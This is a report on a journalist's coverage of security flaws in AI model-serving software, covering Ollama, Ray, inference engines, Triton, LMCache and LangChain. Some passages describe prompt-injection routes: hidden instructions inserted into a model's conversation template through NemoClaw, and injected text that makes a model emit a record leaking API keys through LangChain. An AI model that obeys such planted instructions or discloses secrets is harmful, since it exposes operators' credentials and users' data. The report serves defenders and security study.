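# Ravie Lakshmanan's reporting on vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure and model-serving software

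## Who is Ravie Lakshmanan, and how does he report on AI infrastructure?

Ravie Lakshmanan is a cybersecurity journalist who writes for The Hacker News, a trade news site for security professionals. He covers, among other subjects, security flaws in the software that runs artificial intelligence models. This software loads a model onto a machine, answers the requests sent to it and connects it to other tools. Companies, universities and hobbyists run it themselves, and much of it is free and open source. A flaw in it can give an outsider access to the passwords, data and computing power behind an AI service. Security companies find most of the flaws he covers, and he relays their findings in short news reports.

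Lakshmanan came to journalism from programming. In an undated biography on his personal site, he lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from Amrita School of Engineering, programming jobs at the IT company Infosys and the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and a dual master's degree in journalism and computer science from Columbia University. He then covered financial technology, cryptocurrencies and wealth management for the magazine Financial Planning, and built news products as an engineer at the Indian news site Scroll.in. He links to small machine-learning systems he has built, including a spam filter, an image classifier and a neural network that summarises news articles. He lists "algorithmic accountability and fairness in intelligent systems" among his interests.

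In 2019 he reported on security and privacy for the technology site The Next Web. His author page there, *All Articles By Ravie Lakshmanan*, includes a story about fraudsters who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and obtained $243,000.

The biography also describes him as a senior analyst at Logically, where he researched disinformation, but that may be out of date. He still writes for The Hacker News, where his byline appeared on 21 November 2026 and the contact page gives his address as one of three for news tips. AI infrastructure is only part of what he covers. The security company Silent Push's *Ravie Lakshmanan* lists ten of his articles from March to May 2025, mostly about phishing, sanctions, ransomware and state-backed hackers. A vendor chose those articles, so they are a poor measure of his whole output.

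### What lies between a user and a model

When someone types a question into an AI service's single text box, the question may pass through half a dozen pieces of software, often from different makers.

The application comes first, and developers usually build it with a framework such as LangChain or Langflow, which adds instructions to the question, fetches documents and lets the model use outside tools. Swati Khandelwal explained in The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) that Langflow can also make its workflows available as tools to other AI programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for such connections. Some organisations then place a gateway between their applications and the models. Khandelwal described one, Bifrost, in The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands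 Without Credentials* (2026). Bifrost routes requests to more than 20 model providers and stores an API key (a secret string that works like a password) for every provider the operator has connected.

The central program is the inference server, which loads a trained model into memory, runs each request through it and sends back the answer. Ollama, vLLM and NVIDIA Triton are all inference servers. Large installations add other programs to support the server. Ray spreads computing work over many machines, and LMCache speeds up the server by storing data it can reuse. LMCache is the subject of Khandelwal's article in The Hacker News, *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026).

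Operators often run these programs in containers. A container keeps a program apart from others on the same machine, but all the containers share one operating system kernel, the core software that controls the hardware. The machine has graphics processors (GPUs), which do the model's arithmetic, and NVIDIA supplies the tools that let a container use them. The machine often belongs to a cloud company that rents capacity to many customers at once.

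An intruder's gains depend on the layer they breach. An intruder who controls a gateway gets the keys to every connected provider, while one who escapes from a container on a rented machine could reach other customers' work.

### Identifiers, scores and logins

Authentication checks who is making a request before the software acts on it. Without it, anyone who can reach the program can send it instructions. If those instructions let an attacker run commands of their choice on the machine over a network, the flaw allows remote code execution, the most serious outcome in most of these articles. An exposed server is one that anyone on the internet can reach, though it may still be well protected.

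Each publicly known flaw normally receives a CVE, an identifier made of a year and a number. The CVE record describes the flaw, lists the affected versions and usually includes a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical.

The score is less exact than it looks. In December 2025 GitHub, the code-hosting company, filed the record for a flaw in LangChain and scored it 9.3. NIST, the US standards agency, published its own analysis three weeks later in *CVE-2025-68664* (2025). Both judged that an attacker could easily exploit the flaw over a network, without an account or help from a user, but they disagreed on one entry, "scope", which records whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. GitHub said it does and NIST said it does not, and NIST's answer alone lowers the score to 8.2 under the CVSS formula.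 NIST scored the matching flaw in LangChain's JavaScript edition higher than GitHub did, at 9.1 against 8.6, based on the scoring history in *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) from the vulnerability tracker CVEFeed.

A high score also doesn't mean that anyone has used the flaw. Defenders check for that in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps. When Khandelwal wrote about Langflow in November 2026, two Langflow flaws with scores of 9.8 were not in the catalog, though six older ones were.

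### Which articles are his

Several writers at The Hacker News cover this subject, and its web pages make them easy to confuse. The metadata that search engines read lists "The Hacker News" as the author even of signed articles. Only a line under the headline names the writer, and copies of an article can omit it.

Republished copies and news listings name Lakshmanan as the author of some articles. His *Researchers find 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers across 130 countries* reported on an investigation by SentinelOne and Censys in January 2026. ThreatBeat reprinted the opening under his name and referred readers to the original. For the LangChain flaw, CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) and *CVE-2025-68665* both list a Hacker News article of 26 December 2025 with his byline.

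Two more signed articles date from after June 2026. On 1 September he wrote The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026), about attacks on Langflow and on Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. On 21 November he wrote The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), about MONAI Label, a server that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has a fix.)

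Khandelwal wrote the Bifrost, LMCache and November Langflow articles. She also wrote The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), about NVIDIA's software for running AI agents. She therefore wrote much of the site's reporting on AI infrastructure in the second half of 2026.

### How an article is built

A November 2025 article on inference engines in The Hacker News is a good example of the format, though its byline is unconfirmed, so this report credits the site. The article opened by reporting that researchers had found remote code execution flaws in AI software from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and several open-source projects. It then quoted Avi Lumelsky of the security company Oligo, who traced the flaws to one unsafe way of reading data from a network, and described how the mistake had spread as projects copied each other's code.

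The article then listed the affected products with their CVE numbers, scores and the state of each fix, which is the information a system administrator needs most. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, for example, had a score of 8.8 and a fix in version 0.18.2, while Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve remained unpatched. The list was a little rough. Two of the five entries had no identifier, although every issue had one according to the introduction. The site also gave the score for the original flaw in Meta's software as "6.3/9.3" without explaining who had assigned which number.

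The next paragraph described possible consequences, from stolen models to cryptocurrency mining. The site then added coverage of a separate report on the code editor Cursor by Knostic, another security company. The closing advice was about code editors and their extensions. The only guidance for someone running an inference server was the fix status in the list.

Lakshmanan's September 2026 article on Langflow and Rails has a similar structure. It opens with findings from the security company VulnCheck, lists two CVEs with their scores, and quotes a VulnCheck vice president's LinkedIn post at length. It has no advice section and doesn't name a fixed version of Langflow. Confusingly, a count of 360 detections comes right after a paragraph about Rails, and only the next quotation, which lists Langflow settings, makes clear that the count refers to Langflow.

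For his MONAI Label article, Lakshmanan compared a report by Amazon's threat researchers with the project's code, security advisory, list of releases and CVE record. The researchers had reported that AI agents working for a suspected China-linked operator broke into a university server. Lakshmanan found that the maintainers had merged a fix in October, but the newest version available to install dated from 2024. The advisory showed no CVE although one existed, which he attributed to a lag in updating the page. He also specified that the agents took about 11 minutes to reach the point of writing files to the server but gained full control only in a later session, and that Amazon had not confirmed a break-in at a second university.

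The table sets these two articles beside the November 2025 specimen and Khandelwal's four.

| Article | Writer | Source of the finding | What else the writer drew on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engines, Nov 2025 | The Hacker News | Oligo | A separate Knostic report |
| NemoClaw, Aug 2026 | Khandelwal | Oasis Security | Answers from the researcher; NVIDIA's and Ollama's documentation; source code |
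| Langflow and Rails, Sept 2026 | Lakshmanan | VulnCheck | Links to CVE records and an advisory |
| Bifrost, Sept 2026 | Khandelwal | JFrog | CISA's catalog |
| LMCache, Oct 2026 | Khandelwal | JFrog | Source code, a sample configuration, user reports |
| Langflow, Nov 2026 | Khandelwal | IBM | Source code, a public attack-testing tool, CISA's catalog |
| MONAI Label, Nov 2026 | Lakshmanan | Amazon | Code fix, advisory, release list, CVE record |

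The coverage's clearest strength is its speed. Khandelwal's LMCache article appeared on the day JFrog disclosed the flaw. Lakshmanan's LangChain article came three days after the CVE record, and his September article came two days after VulnCheck saw a burst of attacks. The articles also include the vulnerability's identifier, so readers can look up the original advisory, and most give the status of the fix.

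Independent testing is much rarer. In the articles on inference engines, on Langflow and Rails, and on Bifrost, the writers report no comment from the software's makers and no tests except the researchers' own. The documentary checks of late 2026 are an improvement because readers can repeat them, but they show only what a project has published, not whether an attack works as its discoverer describes. For NemoClaw, Khandelwal got answers from Elad Luz, who leads research at Oasis Security, but Luz was speaking for the company that had found the weakness.

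Lakshmanan seldom states his own views in these articles. In September he wrote that VulnCheck's findings pointed to "increased threat actor interest in AI development platforms", since these can give access to credentials and cloud systems. In the MONAI Label article he warned that a merged fix "is not the same as a package you can install". He comments more freely in the site's Weekly Recap. The edition of 29 December 2025, which *CVE-2025-68664* also lists under his name, began by describing the week's news as "many small cracks opening at the same time". In these comments he interprets the news without arguing how AI companies or governments should act.

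### The Hacker News as a business

Mohit Kumar founded The Hacker News on 1 November 2010. It is a different site from Hacker News, the discussion forum that the investment firm Y Combinator runs. On its *About* page, the site describes itself as independent and reports 50 million readers a year, including security executives, government agency leaders and companies that sell security services.

The Hacker News sells advertising to security companies. Its *Advertising Deliverables Guidelines* list eleven formats, from banners to webinars. One is the "Organic Article", a third-person piece of up to 3,000 words that a security company supplies and the site runs in its main news feed alongside regular articles. The piece may include three links to the company's own pages but may not mention competitors, and the site reviews it for accuracy and relevance. Companies can also buy a place in the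 Weekly Recap. An older brochure for advertisers, *MediaKit 2024*, links to sample articles about products from the security companies Cynet, Stellar Cyber and Cato.

Some of the money appears to come from companies whose research the site covers. The banners above both of Lakshmanan's autumn 2026 articles, and above three of Khandelwal's four, have image file names beginning with "wiz". This suggests that the advertiser is Wiz, a cloud security company whose researchers have found several of the flaws in NVIDIA's container tools that the site has reported. The guidelines cover only the material that advertisers supply, and they contain no evidence that buying an advertisement affects which research the newsroom covers or how.

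## Why can strangers reach so many AI servers?

Many AI servers are open to strangers because their operators connected them to the internet and the software doesn't ask for a password. For example, Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware, by default accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. To use it from another computer or from inside a container, an operator can change one setting so that it listens on all of the machine's networks. This exposes it to the internet unless a firewall or router blocks outside traffic. Ollama's interface has no built-in authentication, so anyone who finds the server can send it the same requests its owner can.

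Lakshmanan reported in The Hacker News in January 2026 that the security company SentinelOne and Censys, which maps the internet by scanning it, had found 175,000 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. The two companies blamed choices by thousands of operators rather than a new flaw in the software, according to TechInformed. Lakshmanan's article mistakenly places "the vast majority" of the hosts in China. It gives China's share as a little over 30%, which would make China the largest single location but not a majority.

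### What the counts measure

The figure of 175,000 counts every host that answered at least once during a 293-day scan. *Silent Brothers*, the SentinelLABS study behind the article, reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts over that period. Lakshmanan gives neither the length of the scan nor the number of hosts that stayed online, so a reader could easily mistake 175,000 for the number open on any given day.

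The study says how many hosts appeared once and how many appeared more than 100 times. Subtraction gives the middle row of this table.

| Times the scan saw a host | Share of hosts | Approximate number | Share of observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 36% | 63,000 | Under 1% |
| 2 to 100 | 51% | 89,000 | About 23% |
| More than 100 | 13% | 23,000 | Nearly 76% |

The bottom row is what SentinelLABS calls the persistent core. The scan detected each of those 23,000 hosts about 240 times on average. The researchers also identified 5,000 capable hosts within the whole population that were up 87% of the time. A criminal who wants dependable computing power would care about these smaller groups, but the larger total still matters to anyone whose private documents could be reached through a server that was open for an afternoon.

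None of these figures is a count of vulnerable servers. SentinelLABS describes the persistent hosts as "often lacking authentication" but gives no percentage. It also doesn't report which versions of Ollama they ran, so nobody can work out how many had a particular flaw, such as Ollama's memory leak.

Later counts are hard to compare with this one. In May 2026, the security company Cyera put the number of Ollama servers at 300,000. That is about 70% higher than the count four months earlier, but Cyera's figure is an estimate and the earlier one is a 293-day tally, so they don't establish a trend. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reported a far lower number that September. Researchers at Mysterium VPN had found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, meaning addresses where an AI program answers requests. That is about a fifth of the 293-day Ollama tally, although "AI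 endpoints" sounds like the wider category, so the gap probably comes from how each team searched. Mysterium also found that only 2% of the endpoints, or roughly 735, had a login check. This figure doesn't show how many endpoints ran outdated software.

Finding the owners is difficult too. SentinelLABS sorted the hosts by type of network and found 56% on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. When it used broader tiers, large cloud companies had 32% of the hosts, and telecom and residential networks together had another 32%. Between 16% and 19% of the labels were blank, depending on the method. A cloud company can switch off a customer's server, but often nobody can do the same to a machine in someone's home.

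### What a stranger can do with an open server

The simplest abuse is to use the model for free. An attacker can have it write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity and hardware. A server on a home connection is also attractive because websites tend to trust traffic from home IP addresses. An attacker who can route traffic through the server looks like an ordinary household.

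Tool calling makes an exposed server more dangerous because it lets a model use other software to search a database, open a file or run code. More than 48% of the hosts advertised this ability, and SentinelLABS rated its combination with weak authentication and internet exposure as the most severe risk it had found. A stranger who reaches a text-only model can make it write harmful text. If the model can also search a company's documents, the stranger can ask which API keys appear in them, and a model designed to be helpful may answer.

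The 48% figure probably overstates how many hosts were this dangerous. A model only writes a request to use a tool, and another program has to carry it out. The researchers relied on the capabilities each host reported, and they don't describe testing what was connected to it.

Criminals also sell this access. Security researchers call the theft of AI computing "LLMjacking", after large language models (LLMs). Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, described a resale business they watched for Pillar Security from December 2025 to January 2026. Bots scan the internet for open Ollama and vLLM servers and similar services. Usually two to eight hours later, a second system tests which models each server offers and how good their answers are. A website then sells access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price, and accepts both PayPal and cryptocurrency.

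Cohen and Fogel set up decoy servers, known as honeypots, and recorded 35,000 attack sessions on them, about 972 a day. This figure counts attempts against decoys, not servers that were resold. Some of the sessions may be unrelated to the resale business, since by late January 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate group looking for MCP servers. Lakshmanan covered the resale business in his Ollama article and quoted the researchers' claim of "complete attribution". They had traced it to someone using the alias "Hecker", partly because the site's administration page greeted visitors with that name.

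### The dispute over Ray

An Ollama server is closed to outsiders until someone opens it. With Ray, people disagree about whether the missing login is a flaw. Ray runs on a cluster of machines and executes any program that developers submit as a job through an interface on its dashboard. For years it had no way to check who had sent a job. The security company Bishop Fox reported this in August 2023, and it became CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

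Anyscale, the company behind Ray, fixed four other reported flaws but not this one. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray's whole purpose is to run whatever code a user sends. In the company's view, Ray already trusts anyone who can reach the dashboard, so letting them submit a job gives them no new power, and operators are responsible for keeping untrusted machines out. Anyscale also worried that a built-in login would give operators false confidence and lead them to neglect the security of the network around the cluster. It conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer.

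Oligo Security argued in March 2024 that operators didn't work the way Anyscale assumed. Ready-made templates for setting up Ray in the cloud left the dashboard listening on every network, and so did Ray's own guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. Industry experts Oligo consulted hadn't heard of the job interface. The CVE was also labeled "disputed", and many scanning tools skip disputed entries, so a security team could scan its systems, find nothing and still have an open cluster. Google's open-source vulnerability database, OSV, didn't list the flaw at the time. It now does, in *CVE-2023-48022*, which still marks the flaw as disputed.

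Oligo sells software that monitors running programs, so it has a commercial interest in problems that scanners miss. But its evidence that operators were leaving Ray open is strong, because Oligo found the break-ins.

### The first ShadowRay campaign

Oligo named the attacks ShadowRay. It found hundreds of compromised clusters, each made up of many machines, so its report also refers to thousands of compromised servers. The oldest trace of an intruder dated from 5 September 2023, before the CVE became public. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalog of attack campaigns, gives the end date as March 2024, but Oligo published its report that month, so the attacks may well have continued.

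Most of the clusters already had software that mined cryptocurrency for the intruders, or a remote connection that let them return. One attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 participants in a mining pool. Oligo also found database passwords, access keys for cloud accounts, and tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. It had direct evidence that intruders had copied password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords, and it showed that they could have taken many of the other secrets.

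Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power attackers might have taken were worth almost a billion dollars. This figure doesn't measure what the attackers earned. The highest rental price Oligo mentioned was $858,480 a year for one machine. At that price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,160 machines for a year.

The Hacker News' *AI Platform Vulnerability* (2024), whose byline is unconfirmed, reported these findings and quoted Anyscale's reasons for leaving the interface unchanged. The site later added a statement from Anyscale that no user or customer had reported malicious activity to the company. Anyscale also released a tool that checks whether a cluster is open to the internet. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Before the dispute ended, its *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks*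 (2024) classed the campaign as an incident because the harm had already happened.

### ShadowRay 2.0

In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign, which spread by itself (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0*). The attackers sent a small job to Ray dashboards across the internet, telling each machine to contact an address they were watching. If a machine did so, the attackers knew it would run their code. They then sent it larger jobs and used Ray's own scheduler to place malware on every machine in the cluster, including those the internet couldn't reach directly. The captured clusters then attacked other Ray dashboards.

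The attackers tried to stay hidden. They aimed to use only about 60% of a cluster's processing power and gave their programs the names of ordinary system processes. On one cluster, the mining software occupied nearly 24 gigabytes of graphics memory while Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle. The attackers preferred NVIDIA's A100 chips, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent, and shut down rival miners on the same machines. They also used a tool that can knock websites offline.

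Infected machines fetched a new copy of the malware every 15 minutes from GitLab, a site for sharing code. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November. By 10 November they had moved to GitHub, and when their collection of files there was taken down on 17 November, they posted another the same day. Lumelsky and Elbaz think an AI model wrote some of the malware, because the code had the kind of tidy explanatory comments that models produce. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because people write such comments too.

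Lakshmanan covered the campaign on 20 November 2025. A copy listed as Ground News' *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw* (2025) carries his byline. In his Hacker News article (2025), he calls the campaign "an evolution of a prior wave", which is true of the method, but he omits Oligo's finding that entirely new attackers were behind it.

Lakshmanan correctly described the most confusing figure, more than 230,500 Ray servers, as a count of those that were "publicly accessible". Lumelsky and Elbaz likewise use 230,000 for servers exposed to the internet, and they confirm only "a portion" as vulnerable or already compromised. Some were honeypots. Their report is easy to misread, though. The caption of one chart from Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet, refers to "vulnerable instances". Another caption describes the growth as tenfold, but the text gives a starting point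 of a few thousand servers, and growth from there to more than 200,000 would be far more than tenfold.

Lumelsky and Elbaz also came closer to Anyscale's view of the flaw. They wrote that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed", and the design is safe on a trusted network. By then Anyscale was about to deliver the login it had promised two years earlier. Ray 2.52.0, available by late November 2025, can require a token, a secret that the sender must include with each request, but operators had to turn this on themselves.

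VulnCheck filed a new CVE on 26 November because the protection was off by default, but the CVE program withdrew it six days later. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), from the US government's vulnerability database, says the setting wasn't a valid vulnerability under the security model of the vendor, Anyscale, and that the new entry conflicted with CVE-2023-48022. The program kept that older entry even though it covers the same open interface. MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022*, updated that December, now notes that users can choose token authentication.

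### Attacks through the browser

Keeping a server off the public internet would have stopped both ShadowRay campaigns, but it doesn't stop an attack through the owner's web browser, which runs code from strangers' websites on a machine the server trusts.

Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading data from another, and they identify sites mainly by domain name. A technique called DNS rebinding gets around this. The attacker's domain name first points to the attacker's server, which delivers a web page, and then to the visitor's own computer. Because the name is the same, the browser lets the page exchange data with programs listening there.

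Ray tried to block such requests by rejecting any whose browser label began with "Mozilla", as browsers' labels normally do. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that web standards let a page change that label, which made the attack possible in Firefox and Safari. A developer who ran Ray on a laptop and visited a page that was malicious or carried a malicious advertisement could give an attacker control of the laptop. Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 9.4.

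Criminals used it, or something similar. *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw* (Paganini, 2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that CISA had added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, almost nine months after the CVE became public. CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix it, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), which doesn't identify the attackers or their victims.

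A week later Khandelwal reported a similar weakness in NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs AI agents in a sealed-off environment and can use Ollama to supply the model. Since March 2024, Ollama has checked the site name attached to each request to protect against DNS rebinding attacks from malicious web pages. But it skips that check when it is set to accept connections from beyond its own machine, and NemoClaw used that setting so that containers could reach the model.

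An attacker who got in this way could alter the template that turns each conversation into text for the model. The altered template could add hidden instructions to every later conversation, even when the agent supplied its own. Running the agent in a sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker would be changing the model outside the sandbox.

Elad Luz of Oasis Security told The Hacker News that NemoClaw 0.0.35 fixed it on macOS and Linux. Windows users got a warning during installation but no fix. Luz's team had tested the complete attack only in Firefox on macOS, so they had not shown that it worked on Windows. Nobody had reported a real attack by 25 August 2026.

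## How do the reported flaws let attackers run code or read secrets?

The damage an attacker can do by sending data to an AI program depends on what the program does with that data. In the flaws below, the data could specify a function to run, a region of memory to open or an amount to copy, and the program acted on it without checking it properly.

### ShadowMQ and the danger of pickle

A large model often runs as several processes, sometimes on several machines, that exchange Python objects such as batches of requests. The sender turns each object into bytes (serialization), and the receiver rebuilds it (deserialization). Python's built-in format for this is pickle. Pickle data can include instructions to call a function and use the result, so an attacker who writes the bytes can choose a function that runs commands on the receiving machine. The commands run during loading, before the receiver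 can check the finished object. JSON, a common alternative, holds only plain values such as text, numbers and lists.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (November 2025) describes flaws in inference engines that all came from loading pickle data received over unauthenticated network connections. The engines made these connections with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version, pyzmq, has a function called recv_pyobj that receives a message and unpickles it in one step, but developers can't tell from its name that it uses pickle.

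The article was based on Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, which named the pattern. Oligo first noticed the pattern in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. It then found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Oligo also lists Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve as vulnerable. It recorded working attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server.

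How the mistake spread is less certain than Oligo Security and The Hacker News suggest. Oligo documented copying in SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins "Adapted from vLLM", and in Max Server, which borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. For the other projects, Oligo shows a shared pattern but no copied file. The Hacker News called Meta's flaw the "root cause", but it was only the first one Oligo found. Developers at NVIDIA or Microsoft could have made the same mistake independently by using the same convenient function.

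The projects repaired it in different ways.

| Project | Change | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | JSON instead of pickle | Fixed in October 2024 |
| vLLM | A new engine became the default | Flaw remained in the old engine |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | A check on each message, using a secret key | Fixed in version 0.18.2 |
| Modular Max Server | MessagePack, a compact data format, instead of pickle | Fixed |
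| SGLang | Partial changes | Incompletely fixed |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | Unpatched |

Oligo Security lists the vLLM flaw as fixed. The Hacker News more carefully explained that vLLM had made a different engine the default without repairing the old one, so an operator who chose the old engine would still have had the flaw. vLLM has since removed that engine from its code.

The article left out Oligo's finding that thousands of ZeroMQ connections were open to the internet, some of them clearly on working inference servers. But many of the connections may belong to programs that never use pickle.

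### Why one flaw scored both 6.3 and 9.3

The article gave two scores for Meta's flaw, CVE-2024-50050. The scores use different versions of CVSS, but they differ mainly because the assessors made different assumptions about the attack.

The 6.3 score uses CVSS version 3.1. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024), it is based on an attacker who needs a basic account and does little damage to secrecy, accuracy and availability. The 9.3 score comes from the security company Snyk and uses version 4.0. Snyk also scored the flaw 9.8 under version 3.1, according to Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050*. That score is for an attacker who needs no account and does severe damage in all three respects. Mend.io's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024) applies the milder assumptions under version 4.0.

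| Assumptions | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic account needed, low damage | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Snyk's assessment | 9.8 | 9.3 |

The score changes by at most one point when only the version changes, but by 3.5 points or more when the assumptions change.

In this case, the version 3.1 formula adds a score for how easy the attack is to a score for the damage, then rounds up to one decimal place. The milder assumptions give 2.84 + 3.37 = 6.21, which becomes 6.3. The harsher ones give 3.89 + 5.87 = 9.76, which becomes 9.8. Damage matters more here, since raising it alone would give 8.8, while removing only the need for an account would give 7.3.

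Snyk's assumptions fit the flaw better because Oligo found that the connection had no authentication, and an attacker who can run code can usually read, change or stop anything the program controls. The CVE record, as republished by GCVE (2024), also includes a separate CISA assessment that rates the technical impact as "total", which is hard to reconcile with low damage. SC Media's *Severe Meta Llama issue risks RCE in AI systems* called the flaw "high-severity", but neither 6.3 nor 9.3 falls in that band.

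### The same mistake in 2026

The Hacker News also reported in 2025 that pyzmq had addressed the issue. But the convenience function still unpickled messages in August 2026, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-76850 Detail*, which describes the same flaw in LMDeploy, another inference engine. LMDeploy checked that each message was of the expected type only after unpickling it. Its developers switched to JSON, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-76850* links to the repaired version, 0.16.0.

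LMCache had the same ordering error. When several model processes share one cache, LMCache runs as a separate server that receives their messages over ZeroMQ. Khandelwal explained in The Hacker News that the server unpickled part of a message before checking the message's type. A single message could therefore run an attacker's code. The server accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but LMCache's example Kubernetes setup opened it to every network. The first vulnerable version came out in October 2025, a year after Meta's fix and a month before the ShadowMQ report.

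Khandelwal reported on 7 October 2026 that no fix existed, and one arrived nine days later. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) reports that version 0.5.6 replaces pickle with MessagePack and accepts only listed data types. The new example setups accept connections only from the local machine, and the official containers no longer run LMCache as root, the account with full administrative rights.

Operators may still face other LMCache flaws. Khandelwal mentioned six more reports from one GitHub user, none of which had a CVE or confirmation from the maintainers. Later that day, four more LMCache flaws received CVEs, with descriptions that closely resemble those reports. One of the four lets a stranger run commands through a different part of the server. vuln.today's *Lmcache* marks the pickle flaw as patched but shows no patch for these four.

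### A leaked name in NVIDIA Triton

NVIDIA's Triton server starts a separate process to run models written in Python. The main server and this process exchange data through a region of shared memory that both can read and write. The attack on Triton began with an error message that revealed the region's name, which outsiders aren't supposed to know.

Wiz reported in August 2025 that an attacker could learn the name of Triton's own memory region by sending a request too large for it, because Triton's error reply included the full name. The name is harmless by itself, but an attacker could use it with another Triton feature. To save time, a client can put its input in shared memory and send Triton the region's name instead of the data. Triton didn't check whether that name belonged to the client's memory or to its own.

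An attacker without an account could therefore register Triton's internal memory region as if it were their own, then use ordinary model requests to read and write to it. The region held the messages and records that the two processes used to coordinate. By changing these, the attacker could corrupt the Python process's memory and eventually run code on the server.

A new engineer at the security company Trail of Bits found two separate flaws in Triton during an onboarding exercise. The company's *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* describes how Triton set aside memory for each web request according to the number of pieces the request arrived in. A request normally arrives in one piece, but a sender can split it into a huge number. Triton took this memory from the stack, a small area that a program uses for its current tasks. A request of only 3 megabytes overflowed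 the stack and crashed the server.

Both flaws received a score of 9.8, the same as LMCache's, although the engineer had shown only a crash. The engineer built a tool to try many variations of the attack but found no way to run code. Trail of Bits still calls code execution "a realistic outcome" and points to Wiz's work, which is weak support because Wiz's chain depended on a different mistake. NVIDIA fixed both crashes in version 25.07, released on 4 August 2025, by taking the memory from a larger area and refusing the request if there isn't enough. At least one of the two flaws had been in the code for more than five years.

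### LangChain's reserved key

An attacker can exploit the flaw in LangChain Core without connecting to the vulnerable machine. The program saves its objects as records made of labelled fields, and the reserved label "lc" marks a record as a LangChain object to rebuild when loading the data. LangChain should have protected user data that contained the same label, but it saved the data unchanged.

The simplified records below show the result. They don't use LangChain's real format.

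```
Template saved by LangChain:
  {lc: yes, kind: template, text: "Summarise this page"}

Note typed by a user:
  {lc: yes, kind: template, text: "Lunch at noon"}

The same note, saved after the fix:
  {user data: {lc: yes, kind: template, text: "Lunch at noon"}}
```

Before the fix, LangChain would rebuild the first two records as templates, because nothing distinguished the user's note from a real template. The fix wraps the note so that it remains plain data.

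A lunch note does no harm, but LangChain also had a kind of record that stood for a secret. When the program loaded one, it looked up the named environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program and that often holds an API key, and put its value in the record. Yarden Porat, who found the flaw, explained in Cyata (2025) how an attacker could use this. Several things had to be true for a secret to leak:

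- The application used a version of LangChain Core from before the fix.
- The attacker could place a record in data that the application would save and later load.
- The option to read secrets from the environment was on, as it was by default.
- The secret was in an environment variable, and there was some way for it to get out.

An attacker can meet the second condition through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document that a model will read. The instructions can make the model put the record in the extra fields attached to its answer. LangChain then saves and reloads those fields during routine work such as streaming, logging or keeping a conversation's history. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* therefore warns that "applications trusting their own serialization output are vulnerable".

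The attacker could get the secret by waiting for the application to display the loaded data. Porat also found a way that didn't require seeing the model's answers. LangChain had a list of object types it was allowed to rebuild, and one of them, for Amazon's cloud, contacted a web address as soon as LangChain created it. An attacker could choose the address and have the secret sent with the request.

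Lakshmanan covered the flaw in The Hacker News' *Critical LangChain Core Vulnerability* (2025). His account of the reserved key and the leak of secrets matches Porat's, but he was less precise about code execution, writing that it could "potentially" happen through Jinja2, a template system that can run Python. Cyata explains that loading a malicious record only creates the template, and the application must then fill it in before any code runs. Porat had looked for a way to run code directly but hadn't found one. The official score in *CVE-2025-68664* reflects this, rating the loss of secrecy as high, the power to alter data as low and the effect on availability as none.

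The article also leaves out the wrapper, the part of the patch that fixes the mistake itself. It lists only the three new precautions: LangChain now limits more strictly which objects it will rebuild, blocks Jinja2 templates by default, and reads secrets from the environment only if a developer enables this. It doesn't mention that the newer version of LangChain's event streaming was never vulnerable, which would have helped developers work out whether the flaw affected them.

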